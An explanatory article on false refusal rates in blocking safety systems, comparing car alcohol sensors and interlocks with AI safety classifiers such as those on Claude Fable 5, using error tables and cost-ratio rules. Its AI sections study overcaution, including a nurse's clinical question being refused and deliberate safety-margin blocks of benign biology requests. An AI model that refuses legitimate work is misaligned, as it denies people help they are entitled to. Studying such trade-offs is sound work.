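# Setting Acceptable False Refusal Rates for Safety Systems That Block Their Users

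## What a false refusal is and how blocking systems decide

A false refusal occurs when a safety system blocks a person or request it should have allowed. The opposite error, a missed detection, occurs when the system allows a person or request it should have blocked. Any device or program that can block people makes some errors of both kinds, and its designers or a regulator must decide how many of each to accept.

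Suppose a man who has drunk nothing finishes a night shift and gets into a car with an alcohol sensor. The sensor reads above the legal limit, and the car will not go into gear. He knows the reading is wrong but has no way to make the car move.

A nurse treating a child who has eaten foxglove leaves might ask an AI model how the plant's toxin affects the heart and how much of it is fatal, and the model might refuse to answer. Her question is ordinary clinical work, but someone planning a poisoning could ask it in the same words. Medical vocabulary makes this confusion common. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models for healthcare, includes a category of questions that sound alarming but are medically safe, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. But *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which presents a set of high-risk medical test questions, warns that dangerous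 prompts can look like clinical consultation, teaching or emergency response. A filter that allowed every question phrased like the nurse's would therefore also allow some from people planning a poisoning.

### Score, threshold and enforcement

The car and the AI model follow the same steps to reach a refusal. A detector first turns what it observes into a number. For the car, this is an estimate of the driver's blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. For the AI model, it may be a score for how closely a request matches a forbidden category. The system then compares the number with a threshold, the value at which it blocks. If the number reaches the threshold, the car does not move or the answer does not appear, despite the person's wishes.

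Different people can control each step. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that engineers can tune to any threshold, for example anywhere from zero to 0.08. The paper leaves the choice of threshold, and of what the car does when a driver reaches it, to carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The engineers who build the sensor may therefore not control how many sober drivers the system blocks.

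### The four outcomes

The system can block or allow a user, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, suppose 1,000 drivers get into cars that block at a BAC of 0.08, the legal limit for driving in almost all US states. Of these drivers, 900 have a BAC of 0.07 and may lawfully drive, while 100 have a BAC of 0.09 and may not. The sensor is right on average, but single readings vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01.

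| | Over the limit (100 drivers) | Under the limit (900 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Car blocks** | Correct block (true positive): 84 | False refusal (false positive): 143 |
| **Car allows** | Missed detection (false negative): 16 | Correct pass (true negative): 757 |

Four fractions follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous cases that the system blocks | correct blocks / (correct blocks + missed detections) | 84/100 = 84% |
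| Specificity | Share of harmless cases that the system allows | correct passes / (correct passes + false refusals) | 757/900 = 84% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are dangerous | (correct blocks + missed detections) / all cases | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Predictive value | Share of blocked cases that were in fact dangerous | correct blocks / (correct blocks + false refusals) | 84/227 = 37% |

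The false refusal rate is one minus the specificity. Here it is 16%, meaning that the cars stop 16 of every 100 drivers who are under the limit. It is easily confused with the share of stopped drivers who are under the limit, which is 63% because far more drivers are under the limit than over it. Anyone quoting an error rate therefore needs to say which group it is a share of.

Filling in such a table requires knowing the truth independently of the system under test. This is fairly easy for alcohol. *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, a paper by Allen, Campbell and colleagues on modelling the outcomes of in-car alcohol detection, relies on a reference instrument that measures the same driver. No instrument measures what the nurse intends, so people or other models have to sort harmless AI requests from dangerous ones by written rules, and two careful graders may disagree.

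### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

In this example, drivers count as dangerous if they are over the legal limit. The car stops any driver whose sensor reading is above a threshold, which the designer can set higher or lower than the legal limit. The table below uses the same 1,000 drivers and changes first the threshold, then the sensor.

| Threshold | Scatter of readings (standard deviation) | False refusals (of 900) | Missed detections (of 100) |
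|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 450 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 143 | 16 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 0.005 | 20 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.09 lets every driver whose reading falls between the two drive. Most of them are lawful drivers whose readings came out too high, so false refusals drop from 143 to 20. But 34 of them are over the limit. The sensor cannot distinguish the two groups, since a driver in either one can produce a reading of 0.085. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

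In the last row the threshold is back at 0.08 and the readings scatter half as widely. Both errors fall because the two bell curves now barely overlap. Allen and colleagues distinguish a detector's accuracy, which is how close its measurements come to the true value, from its precision, which is how close they come to each other. Improving either one can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

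How often a driver is falsely refused also depends on how far the driver's alcohol level is below the threshold. With the original sensor and a threshold of 0.08, a driver at 0.05 would fail about once in 740 attempts, and measurement scatter alone would almost never stop a driver at zero. Allen and colleagues therefore insist that sensitivity and specificity describe a device together with the people who use it, and that calculating them requires weighting the results to match the real mix of drivers.

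Their bell curve covers only random error, not broken devices or other substances that the sensor registers as alcohol. The man coming off his night shift has drunk nothing, so one of these is the likelier cause of his trouble, and a slightly higher threshold might not help him.

### What counts as a mistake

Whether a block is a false refusal depends on a rule set in advance. A driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04% may lawfully drive in most of the United States. If that driver has an ignition interlock, a breath tester that courts often order after a drunk-driving conviction, the device will usually stop the car from starting. That refusal is correct under the interlock programme's rules.

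AI developers draw such lines too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic blocks requests it considers "dual-use", meaning they could serve beneficial or harmful ends, and it lists toxicology among them. It counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the restricted scope. A toxicologist can therefore have an honest research question blocked, and the company would count the block as correct. The nurse's case depends on whether her question falls under clinical care, where Anthropic wants the model to help more, or under toxicology.

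Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely benign but that it blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. It counts these refusals as false positives. In AI, wrongly blocking a request is usually called over-refusal, and wrongly allowing one is called under-refusal.

### Blocking, warning and consent

A positive reading need not lead to a block. Allen and colleagues list several possible responses: the car could refuse to go into gear, run at a low top speed in a "limp mode", or only show a warning. The device cannot tell a true positive from a false one, so it treats the sober drivers it misjudges the same way as the drunk drivers it detects. A mistaken warning may only annoy a sober driver, who can ignore it, but some drunk drivers will also ignore a correct one. A false positive becomes a false refusal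 only when the car restricts the driver because of it, and blocking is the fullest restriction.

AI systems have their own middle course, called a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The nurse might still get a good answer this way if the weaker model is capable enough.

When a system blocks the user also matters, at least in cars. In its 2026 report to the US Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA judges that preventing or limiting movement is likely to work before a car sets off. Once the car is moving, stopping it in its lane could create a new danger.

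People also differ in whether they chose the system that blocks them. Someone who installs a website blocker to stay away from gambling has accepted its mistakes and can remove it. A driver with a court-ordered interlock did not choose it, but has been convicted of an offense. In 2021 Congress legislated for alcohol detection in all new passenger cars, which would expose buyers with no such conviction to false refusals. NHTSA pointed out in a January 2024 notice that federal law bars manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, but not individual owners. If a mandatory system annoys enough owners, they may switch it off.

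The AI filter fits neither pattern neatly. The company imposes it as a condition of using the product, but a user who dislikes it can switch to another product. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can turn off the automatic change of model, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. The checks run on every request regardless of this setting.

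### Alcohol sensors, ignition interlocks and AI classifiers

A passive in-car alcohol sensor estimates a driver's alcohol level without requiring the driver to do anything. The main US effort to build one is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a joint programme of NHTSA and the car industry. Its breath sensor draws in cabin air and measures how much infrared light the alcohol and carbon dioxide each absorb. The system uses the carbon dioxide to work out how much the breath has been diluted. Pirooz and colleagues explain that exhaled breath contains about 5% carbon dioxide, far more than ordinary air, and that the ratio of alcohol to carbon dioxide stays the same as the breath disperses. If the exhaled carbon dioxide reaches the sensor at 0.5%, the breath has been diluted about tenfold, so the system multiplies its alcohol reading by ten. It then converts breath alcohol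 to blood alcohol, assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath.

That last step adds an error that averaging repeated readings will not remove, because human ratios vary. Pirooz and colleagues cite a range from 1,128 to 2,989. A driver with a ratio of 1,500 and a true BAC of 0.06 would register as 0.084. A second DADSS design does not use breath. DADSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a touch sensor that shines infrared light into the fingertip or palm and measures alcohol under the skin.

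NHTSA takes "passive" to mean that the system works without direct action from the people in the car, which rules out any sensor that a driver must blow towards. The breath sensor of Pirooz and colleagues may still need a short directed breath when the sample is poor, such as when the driver is wearing a mask. As of February 2026, NHTSA knew of no technology in production vehicles that could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit.

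The ignition interlock is older and is not designed to be unobtrusive. NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013) define it as a device that lets a driver start the vehicle if the breath alcohol concentration is below a "set point" and prevents a start at or above it. The driver blows into the device before each journey. After a failed test, the interlock must keep the car from starting for a period before it accepts another sample. It also requires retests while the engine is running, to catch drivers who had a sober friend start the car or who drink on the way, and a data logger records every attempt. NHTSA notes that the set point is usually 0.02, a quarter of the ordinary legal limit. The user is usually a convicted driver on probation.

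A safety classifier is an automated filter, separate from the AI model that it guards and usually much smaller. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build them. The developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that defines allowed and forbidden classes of content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then generates many example requests and answers for each class, including translations and imitations of known tricks for getting past filters. The developers train one classifier on these examples to screen the guarded model's inputs and another to screen its outputs. They also include harmless queries in the training data so that the classifiers learn not to block such queries.

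The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Refusals can also come from other layers, including the main model, which developers train to decline some requests. The nurse sees that she did not get her answer, but she may not be able to tell which layer caused the refusal.

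## From an error rate to a number of people blocked

A false refusal rate is the share of harmless cases that a system blocks. The number of people blocked also depends on how many decisions the system makes, so a system with a rate that sounds negligible can still block millions.

### Errors across 227 billion trips

In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA says there are 227 billion driving trips in the United States each year. It warns that a detection system with 99.9% accuracy could still make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. That range includes both false refusals and missed detections.

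By the agency's own figures, 0.1% of decisions are wrong, which comes to 227 million errors in 227 billion trips. That is more than twice the top of the agency's range. To make only 10 million errors, a system would need an accuracy of about 99.996%.

NHTSA gives no calculation. It tells Congress that the findings of its previous report, from December 2024, have not changed materially, but that report included no trip count or 99.9% figure. In it, the agency said only that test methods need to consider false positives, and defined the term in a footnote.

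An unstated assumption may explain the gap. If only a tenth of trips were in cars with the technology, as might happen in the first years of a mandate, there would be 22.7 million errors. Or the agency may have counted only drivers who had drunk something. Allen and colleagues estimate that these drivers make 2.11% of drives, which would give 4.8 million errors. But applied to all the country's driving, the error rate gives 227 million errors. Allen and colleagues get a similar figure from a different calculation. They start from 600 million drives a day and find that a system with 99.9% specificity would stop 588,000 unimpaired drivers daily, or about 215 million a year.

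The trip count is also an estimate, but it is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. It comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2023), which asked roughly 5,100 people a year about their travel the previous day. Drivers averaged 2.44 trips a day in 2022, and the foundation multiplied this by 365 and by the number of drivers in the country. The next edition, *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024), estimated 229 billion trips, which would add only 2 million errors.

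A bigger difficulty is that "accuracy" combines missed impaired drivers and false refusals. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the system missed 0.1% of those, it would let an impaired person drive 127,000 times, and virtually all of its 227 million errors would be false refusals. By the same count, a car with no sensor would be right on 99.94% of trips, because it would let everyone drive and almost everyone is under the limit. A device that never blocked anyone could therefore satisfy a rule that required only 99.9% accuracy.

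### How many of the stopped drivers are over the limit

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each describes one group of drivers. For a DADSS prototype that drivers blow towards, Allen and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 99.93% from driving tests with human subjects, weighted to the expected mix of US drivers. At that specificity, the prototype would wrongly block 700 of every million drives by people under the limit.

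The predictive value, the share of stopped drivers who really are over the limit, also requires a base rate:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false refusal rate × (1 − base rate))

Allen and colleagues estimate that drivers with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 make 0.55% of all drives. Dividing the 127 million episodes by 227 billion trips gives about 0.056%, roughly a tenth of that estimate. The table applies the prototype's error rates to both percentages.

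| Per million drives | Base rate 0.55% (roadside survey) | Base rate 0.056% (self-reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Drives over the limit | 5,500 | 559 |
| Correct blocks | 5,038 | 512 |
| Missed detections | 462 | 47 |
| False refusals | 696 | 700 |
| Predictive value | 88% | 42% |

The number of false refusals barely changes, since almost all drivers are under the limit in both columns, but the number of correct blocks falls by 90%. About one in eight blocked drivers is under the limit at the first base rate, and more than half are at the second. False refusals and correct blocks would be equally common if about one drive in 1,300 were over the limit.

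Predictive value is also an average over people who differ greatly in how often they drink and drive. CDC, the US public health agency, cites a 2023 survey in which 5.9% of people aged 16 and over had driven under the influence of alcohol in the past year. For someone who never does, such as the man coming off his night shift, every block is a false refusal, even if 88% of blocks nationally are correct.

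The base rate could also change once the cars are on the road. If drunk drivers learn that the car will not move and stop trying to drive it, this deterrent effect would lower the system's predictive value, because a smaller share of the remaining blocks would be correct.

### Why the two base rates differ tenfold

The higher estimate combines the 2013–2014 National Roadside Survey, which measured drivers' alcohol levels, with a 2017 survey of household travel. It implies about 3.3 million drives over the alcohol limit every day, compared with about 350,000 under the lower estimate.

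The lower figure rests on people's memory and judgement. CDC asks survey respondents how many times in the past 30 days they have driven when they have had "perhaps too much to drink". It multiplies each answer by 12 and adds up the results to get a national total. A driver at 0.09 who felt fine would answer zero, and others may forget or prefer not to admit it. Some drivers below 0.08 may report that they drank too much, which would raise the total. An "episode" may also cover more than one trip, such as driving from a bar to a friend's house and then home.

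The years also differ, since the self-reports cover 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel, and the trip count covers 2022. The CDC's page now gives 125 million episodes for 2020 instead of 127 million, but this hardly affects the result.

The roadside figure better predicts what a sensor would encounter, because it uses the same 0.08 limit and does not depend on how drivers judge themselves. However, it is old, and Allen and colleagues do not explain how they extended the roadside results to all drives. If the survey oversampled the hours when people drink, and Allen and colleagues did not fully correct for this, 0.55% would be too high.

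The 42% may also be too pessimistic because the table keeps specificity fixed, while specificity depends on how many lawful drivers are close to the limit. Allen and colleagues give the example of a sensor that wrongly stops 10% of drivers between 0.05 and 0.08, 0.01% of those with less alcohol, and almost no one at zero. Applying those rates to their estimated mix of drivers gives about 311 false refusals per million drives. Drivers between 0.05 and 0.08 account for 310 of them, although they make only 0.31% of drives. If all drinking before driving were ten times rarer than in the roadside data, these false refusals would also fall, and the predictive value would stay near 88%. False refusals caused by broken sensors or other substances would not fall in the same way.

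### The chance of at least one false refusal

If each use has the same chance *p* of a false refusal and outcomes are independent, an individual driver's chance of at least one false refusal in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average driver makes about 890 trips a year, so 1,000 uses take between 13 and 14 months.

| False refusal rate per use | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
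| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.07% (the DADSS prototype) | 7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |

Ten thousand trips is about eleven years of driving. By this formula, keeping the chance of even one false refusal below 10% over 50 years would require a rate of about one in 420,000 trips.

But the formula's assumptions are doubtful. In Allen and colleagues' example, a driver who never drinks has about a one in 10 million chance of being wrongly blocked per drive, or one in 10,000 over 1,000 drives. Someone who often drives home after dinner at a blood alcohol level of 0.07 would face a one in ten chance each time. Other causes of error also repeatedly affect the same person or car. A driver whose blood-to-breath alcohol ratio is unusually low will get falsely high readings every time they drive after drinking, and a faulty sensor may fail every morning until a mechanic replaces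 it.

This clustering changes how many people the errors affect. Suppose 1,000 people each use a system 1,000 times, and it makes 1,000 false refusals in total. If the errors are independent, about 632 people get at least one. If all the errors fall on ten people, those ten get 100 each and the other 990 get none. The false refusal rate is 0.1% in both cases, but in the second, those ten people would find the system close to unusable.

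### The same arithmetic for AI

AI models handle even more requests than American drivers make trips. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, about the refusal rate that one AI classifier has reached, a safety system would block 1.25 million messages a day, or 456 million a year. That is about twice the 227 million errors in the car example, even though the error rate is half as high.

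Today's volume is probably higher. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, while the 2025 figure was based on 700 million weekly users. If all of them used it weekly and sent as many messages each as before, the total would be about 3.6 billion messages a day.

The 2025 figures average about 25 messages per user per week, so an average user would send 1,000 in 40 weeks. If each message had an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, 39% of such users would get at least one false refusal in that time. Exposure also grows as people get used to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

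Predictive value is harder to work out for AI because the base rate of dangerous requests is uncertain. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, 44% of flags would be correct. If one in 1,000 were harmful, only 7% would be correct, with 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones per million conversations.

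This is tolerable for a system that helps people decide which conversations to review, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it. If the same flags blocked users, about 13 of every 14 blocks would be false refusals at the lower base rate. These figures are calculated by treating the stronger classifier's labels as correct, but those labels can also be wrong.

### Per request, per session or per user

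A car's alcohol sensor makes one main decision per trip, so the trip is a natural unit for counting its errors, but AI use has no such obvious unit. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false refusals, and it is not directly comparable to a rate per request.

Suppose ten users each have ten sessions of 20 requests, and the safeguards trigger in five of the 100 sessions. In the first case below, the safeguards block one request from each of five users. In the second, they block every request in five sessions, all belonging to one biologist.

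| | Five users, one block each | One user, 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests blocked | 5/2,000 = 0.25% | 100/2,000 = 5% |
| Share of sessions with a block | 5/100 = 5% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Share of users who meet a block | 5/10 = 50% | 1/10 = 10% |

A company could truthfully report 5% of sessions in either case. The rate per request measures how much work the system interrupts, while the rate per user is the share of people it affects. A rate per user also needs a time period, because it rises the longer people use the product.

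At launch, Fable 5 was more like the second case than the first. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries, knowing that many of them would be legitimate. Someone who used the model only for biology would have had nearly every request sent to a weaker model, while a novelist might never have been blocked.

The mix of requests matters as much as the unit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which counts sessions rather than benchmark tasks. The test questions may also contain far more science and programming than ordinary use does.

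In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but the effect on total fallbacks depends on biology's share of them. The total would have fallen by about 43% if biology had accounted for half of all fallbacks, and by less than 9% if it had accounted for a tenth. Anthropic later reported that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, also produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the 5% figure describes Fable 5 at launch, not the current product. A nurse who asks about poisons every day would learn little from these averages, because she would need the false refusal rate for clinical questions like hers.

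## Weighing false refusals against missed detections

False refusals and missed detections do different amounts of harm, so counting errors is not enough to decide how strict a system should be. A sober driver whose car will not move may lose a day's pay, while a drunk driver whom the sensor misses may kill someone. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, compare the two by assigning each error a number for the harm it does.

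### The value equation

Allen and colleagues define the value of an alcohol sensor as its benefit minus its harm:

value = (benefit of a correct block × sensitivity × drives over the limit) − (harm of a false refusal × false refusal rate × drives under the limit)

They regard the size of the benefit and the harm as subjective, and expect both to be smaller if the car only gives a warning.

The equation leaves out missed detections. Allen and colleagues treat them as neutral, because a drunk driver whom the sensor misses does what he would have done in a car without one. Leaving them out does not affect the choice of threshold. The first term equals the benefit of stopping every drunk driver, which is the same at any threshold, minus the benefit lost through misses. The threshold with the highest value is therefore also the one with the lowest total loss from errors, if each missed detection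 counts as a loss equal to the benefit of a correct block.

All outcomes need to be measured from the same baseline. Someone who counted a life saved for a correct block and a life lost for a miss would count the same life twice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a similar mistake in a published set of bank loan data, which assigned a cost to rejecting a good customer but none to rejecting a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either rejection.

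A missed detection is no worse than having no sensor only if drivers don't rely on the sensor. NHTSA has asked whether people who have drunk less than the limit might think they are safe to drive because the car lets them. If a driver over the limit would have taken a taxi but drove because the car allowed it, the missed detection would be worse than having no sensor.

### The cost-ratio rule

The same costs give a rule for a single case. Let *p* be the probability that a driver or request is dangerous, C_f the cost of a false refusal and C_m the cost of a missed detection. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_f, since it does harm only if the case is harmless. Allowing has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Blocking is cheaper when

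*p* × C_m > (1 − *p*) × C_f

which rearranges to

*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a false refusal and a missed detection are equally bad, the system should block any case that is more likely dangerous than harmless. If a missed detection is 99 times as bad, the system should block whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%, even though nearly all the cases just above that threshold are harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests as a safety margin, which fits this reasoning.

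The harm from an error need not be financial, and it can differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 by refusing an honest card purchase, because this annoys the customer, and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. It earns 2% of the price by approving an honest purchase and loses the whole price by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $5,000 purchase if it exceeds about 2%.

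The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Elkan points out that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to zero or one, so designers have to find the right cut-off by testing. Scores can also be wrong when the base rate of harmful requests differs between training and use. Suppose developers train a filter on a set of requests, half of them harmful, and it gives a new request a 90% chance of being harmful. If only one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, the correct probability for that request is about 0.9%.

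### Capping one error instead

Assigning costs to the errors is the hard part. In *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for sorting rare cases from common ones, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) observe that these costs are usually unknown and that assigning them is sometimes "difficult or immoral". They compare the cost-ratio rule with the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and then minimizes the other.

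A regulator could, for example, allow at most 500 false refusals per million harmless drives and require manufacturers to catch as many drunk drivers as they can within that limit. The regulator would not need to estimate how much harm either error does. It also would not need to know how many drivers are drunk, because the false refusal rate is measured only on harmless drives and the missed detection rate only on drunk drivers.

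Testing can show only that a system probably meets its cap. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 10,000 harmless test requests, which exactly meets a cap of 0.1%. Its true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) therefore requires only that the cap hold with high probability, and a rule that uses a cap must specify that probability.

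A cap on false refusals also implies a judgment about how many of them are as bad as one death, even if nobody states it. A regulator who refuses to allow 10,000 more false refusals to prevent one more death has in effect judged those refusals to be worse than the death.

### Three thresholds for an alcohol sensor

Allen and colleagues apply their equation to an example sensor at three thresholds. They multiply 12,000 deaths a year in crashes involving drivers over the limit by the sensor's sensitivity. The last column of the table applies their false refusal figures to NHTSA's estimate of 227 billion trips a year.

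| Threshold (BAC) | Sensitivity | Deaths prevented a year | False stops per million drives | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71% | 8,520 | 5 | 1.1 million |
| 0.08 | 96% | 11,520 | 300 | 68 million |
| 0.06 | 99.98% | 11,998 | 2,134 | 484 million |

Allen and colleagues did not assign a dollar value to a false stop. The break-even costs below are a new calculation from their results and NHTSA's figure of about $14.1 million for the cost of a death. Each is the cost of a false stop at which lowering the threshold would do as much harm as good.

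| Change in threshold | Extra deaths prevented | Value of those deaths prevented | Extra false stops | Break-even cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.08 | 3,000 | $42.3 billion | 67 million | about $630 |
| 0.08 to 0.06 | 478 | $6.7 billion | 416 million | about $16 |

If a false stop costs the person stopped a $40 taxi ride, only the move to 0.08 is worth making, not the move to 0.06. A regulator who chose 0.08 over both alternatives would be acting as if a false stop cost between $16 and $630.

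The two break-even costs differ so much because the share of newly stopped drives that are over the limit is much smaller for the second reduction in the threshold. Out of every million drives, 5,500 are over the limit. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.08 stops another 1,375 of these and 295 lawful drives, so 82% of the newly stopped drives are over the limit. Lowering it again to 0.06 stops another 219 drives over the limit and 1,834 lawful ones, so the share falls to 11%. Dividing the cost of the 12,000 deaths by the number of drives over the limit gives about $136 a drive. If that is the cost of a missed detection, the cost-ratio rule gives the same break-even figures.

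At $100 per false stop, the 0.08 threshold would have a net value of about $156 billion a year, compared with about $121 billion for the 0.06 threshold. Allen and colleagues suggest asking whether a system's benefit outweighs its harm. That test compares each threshold only with having no sensor, so the 0.06 threshold passes easily even though the 0.08 threshold would be worth more.

### How far the break-even costs hold

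The drunkest drivers are involved in most of the deaths, so multiplying deaths by sensitivity wrongly treats every drive over the limit as equally deadly. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), 68% of the 11,904 people who died in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes in 2024 were in crashes with a driver whose blood alcohol concentration was 0.15 or above. Even a threshold of 0.10 would catch nearly all of those drivers.

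In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research group funded by car insurers, estimated that keeping all drivers below 0.10 would save 9,243 lives a year and keeping them below 0.08 would save 10,158. The difference of 915 lives is less than a third of the 3,000 in the simpler model, so the break-even cost of moving from 0.10 to 0.08 drops from $630 to about $190. This figure is rough because IIHS assumed that the limits work perfectly, while the false stops come from an imperfect sensor.

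The model's estimate that moving the threshold to 0.06 would prevent 478 deaths is probably too high, because the extra drunk drivers caught would be only just over the limit. But the model leaves out any benefit from stopping drivers at 0.07, who are within the limit but still pose some risk. IIHS estimated that lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.05 would save another 1,239 lives. Adding all of them to the 478 would raise the break-even cost to about $58, but a 0.06 threshold would not save them all.

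IIHS's *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is in reach* estimates that fewer lives would be saved than are lost in crashes involving drunk drivers, because some of those crashes would have happened even if the drivers had been sober. But the calculation also leaves out everyone who survives with injuries. NHTSA puts the total harm from alcohol-impaired driving in 2019 at $296 billion, about twice the value of that year's deaths at $14.1 million each. Including the other harm might therefore double the break-even costs, if that harm falls in proportion to deaths.

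Another assumption is that a blocked driver stays off the road. IIHS notes that a sober passenger could press the touch sensor or breathe towards the breath sensor, and suggests a camera to check who is in the driver's seat. A blocked driver might also switch to an older car without a sensor. IIHS estimates that 12 years after a mandate the technology would save 4,632 lives a year, less than half the long-term figure, because so many fatal crashes involve older vehicles.

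Blocking drivers can also cause deaths. NHTSA has raised the case of a driver stranded late at night in bad weather. IIHS considers this risk small because most people can phone for a ride, and it cites national records of about 20 hypothermia deaths a year linked to vehicles outside traffic. But those records cover 2008 to 2011, when hardly any cars blocked their drivers. Moving from 0.08 to 0.06 would cause as many deaths as it prevented if just one in every 870,000 of the extra false stops led to a death.

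### The case against adding up costs

Even if the figures are accurate, a total doesn't show who is harmed. Nearly all the example sensor's false stops fall on people who drink a little and then drive. A driver whose blood-to-breath alcohol ratio makes every reading too high might be stopped every Friday. His tenth stop may harm him far more than his first, for instance if he loses his job over it, but an average cost per stop counts them equally.

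The benefits are also unevenly distributed. NHTSA reports that 61% of the people who died in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes in 2024 were the impaired drivers themselves and 12% were their passengers. The other 27% were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. If lawful drivers should bear a burden only to protect that 27%, the break-even cost of moving to 0.08 falls from $630 to about $170, and the break-even cost of moving to 0.06 falls to about $4.

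The law professor Michael Rich objects on behalf of drunk drivers as well as sober ones. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) lists autonomy, privacy and bodily integrity among the interests that technology that makes crimes impossible can harm, and uses DADSS as a main example. Ordinary laws forbid an act but leave people able to choose it, whereas a car that will not move removes the choice. In an essay for his university, *In My Words*, Rich asks how much people should value the freedom to make a wrong choice when the consequences can be terrible.

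If that freedom has value, even a correct block has a cost, which the simple rule ignores. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), on when courts may detain people to prevent crimes, discusses a formula that covers all four outcomes. If a correct block costs the driver A, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + C_m − A). With a false stop at $50 and a missed detection at $136, the system should block when the probability of danger exceeds 27%. If a correct block also costs $50 in lost freedom, the threshold rises to 37%. Few people would value the freedom to drive drunk at $50, but the freedom to ask an AI model an unwelcome question may deserve more weight.

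The oldest objection comes from criminal law, where the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Legal scholars have read this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Under the cost-ratio rule, a court should then convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. With the same ratio, a false stop by the alcohol sensor would count as a cost of about $1,360, which is more than either break-even cost.

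Others have read Blackstone as demanding ten false acquittals for each false conviction. No threshold can guarantee that ratio because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, it also depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases that come to court. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* describes Blackstone's principle as a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions, and says that nobody wants courts to aim for exactly ten.

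Critics reply that the preference needs a justification. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces its prominence partly to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and argues that its modern defenders focus too narrowly on the consequences in individual cases. *Burden of Proof*, an article on legal standards, compares a court with a doctor. A doctor who decided in advance that leaving ten sick patients untreated was better than treating one patient needlessly would be ignoring the effects of the disease and the treatment. The comparison suits alcohol sensors better than trials, because a blocked driver loses a journey but receives no punishment or criminal record.

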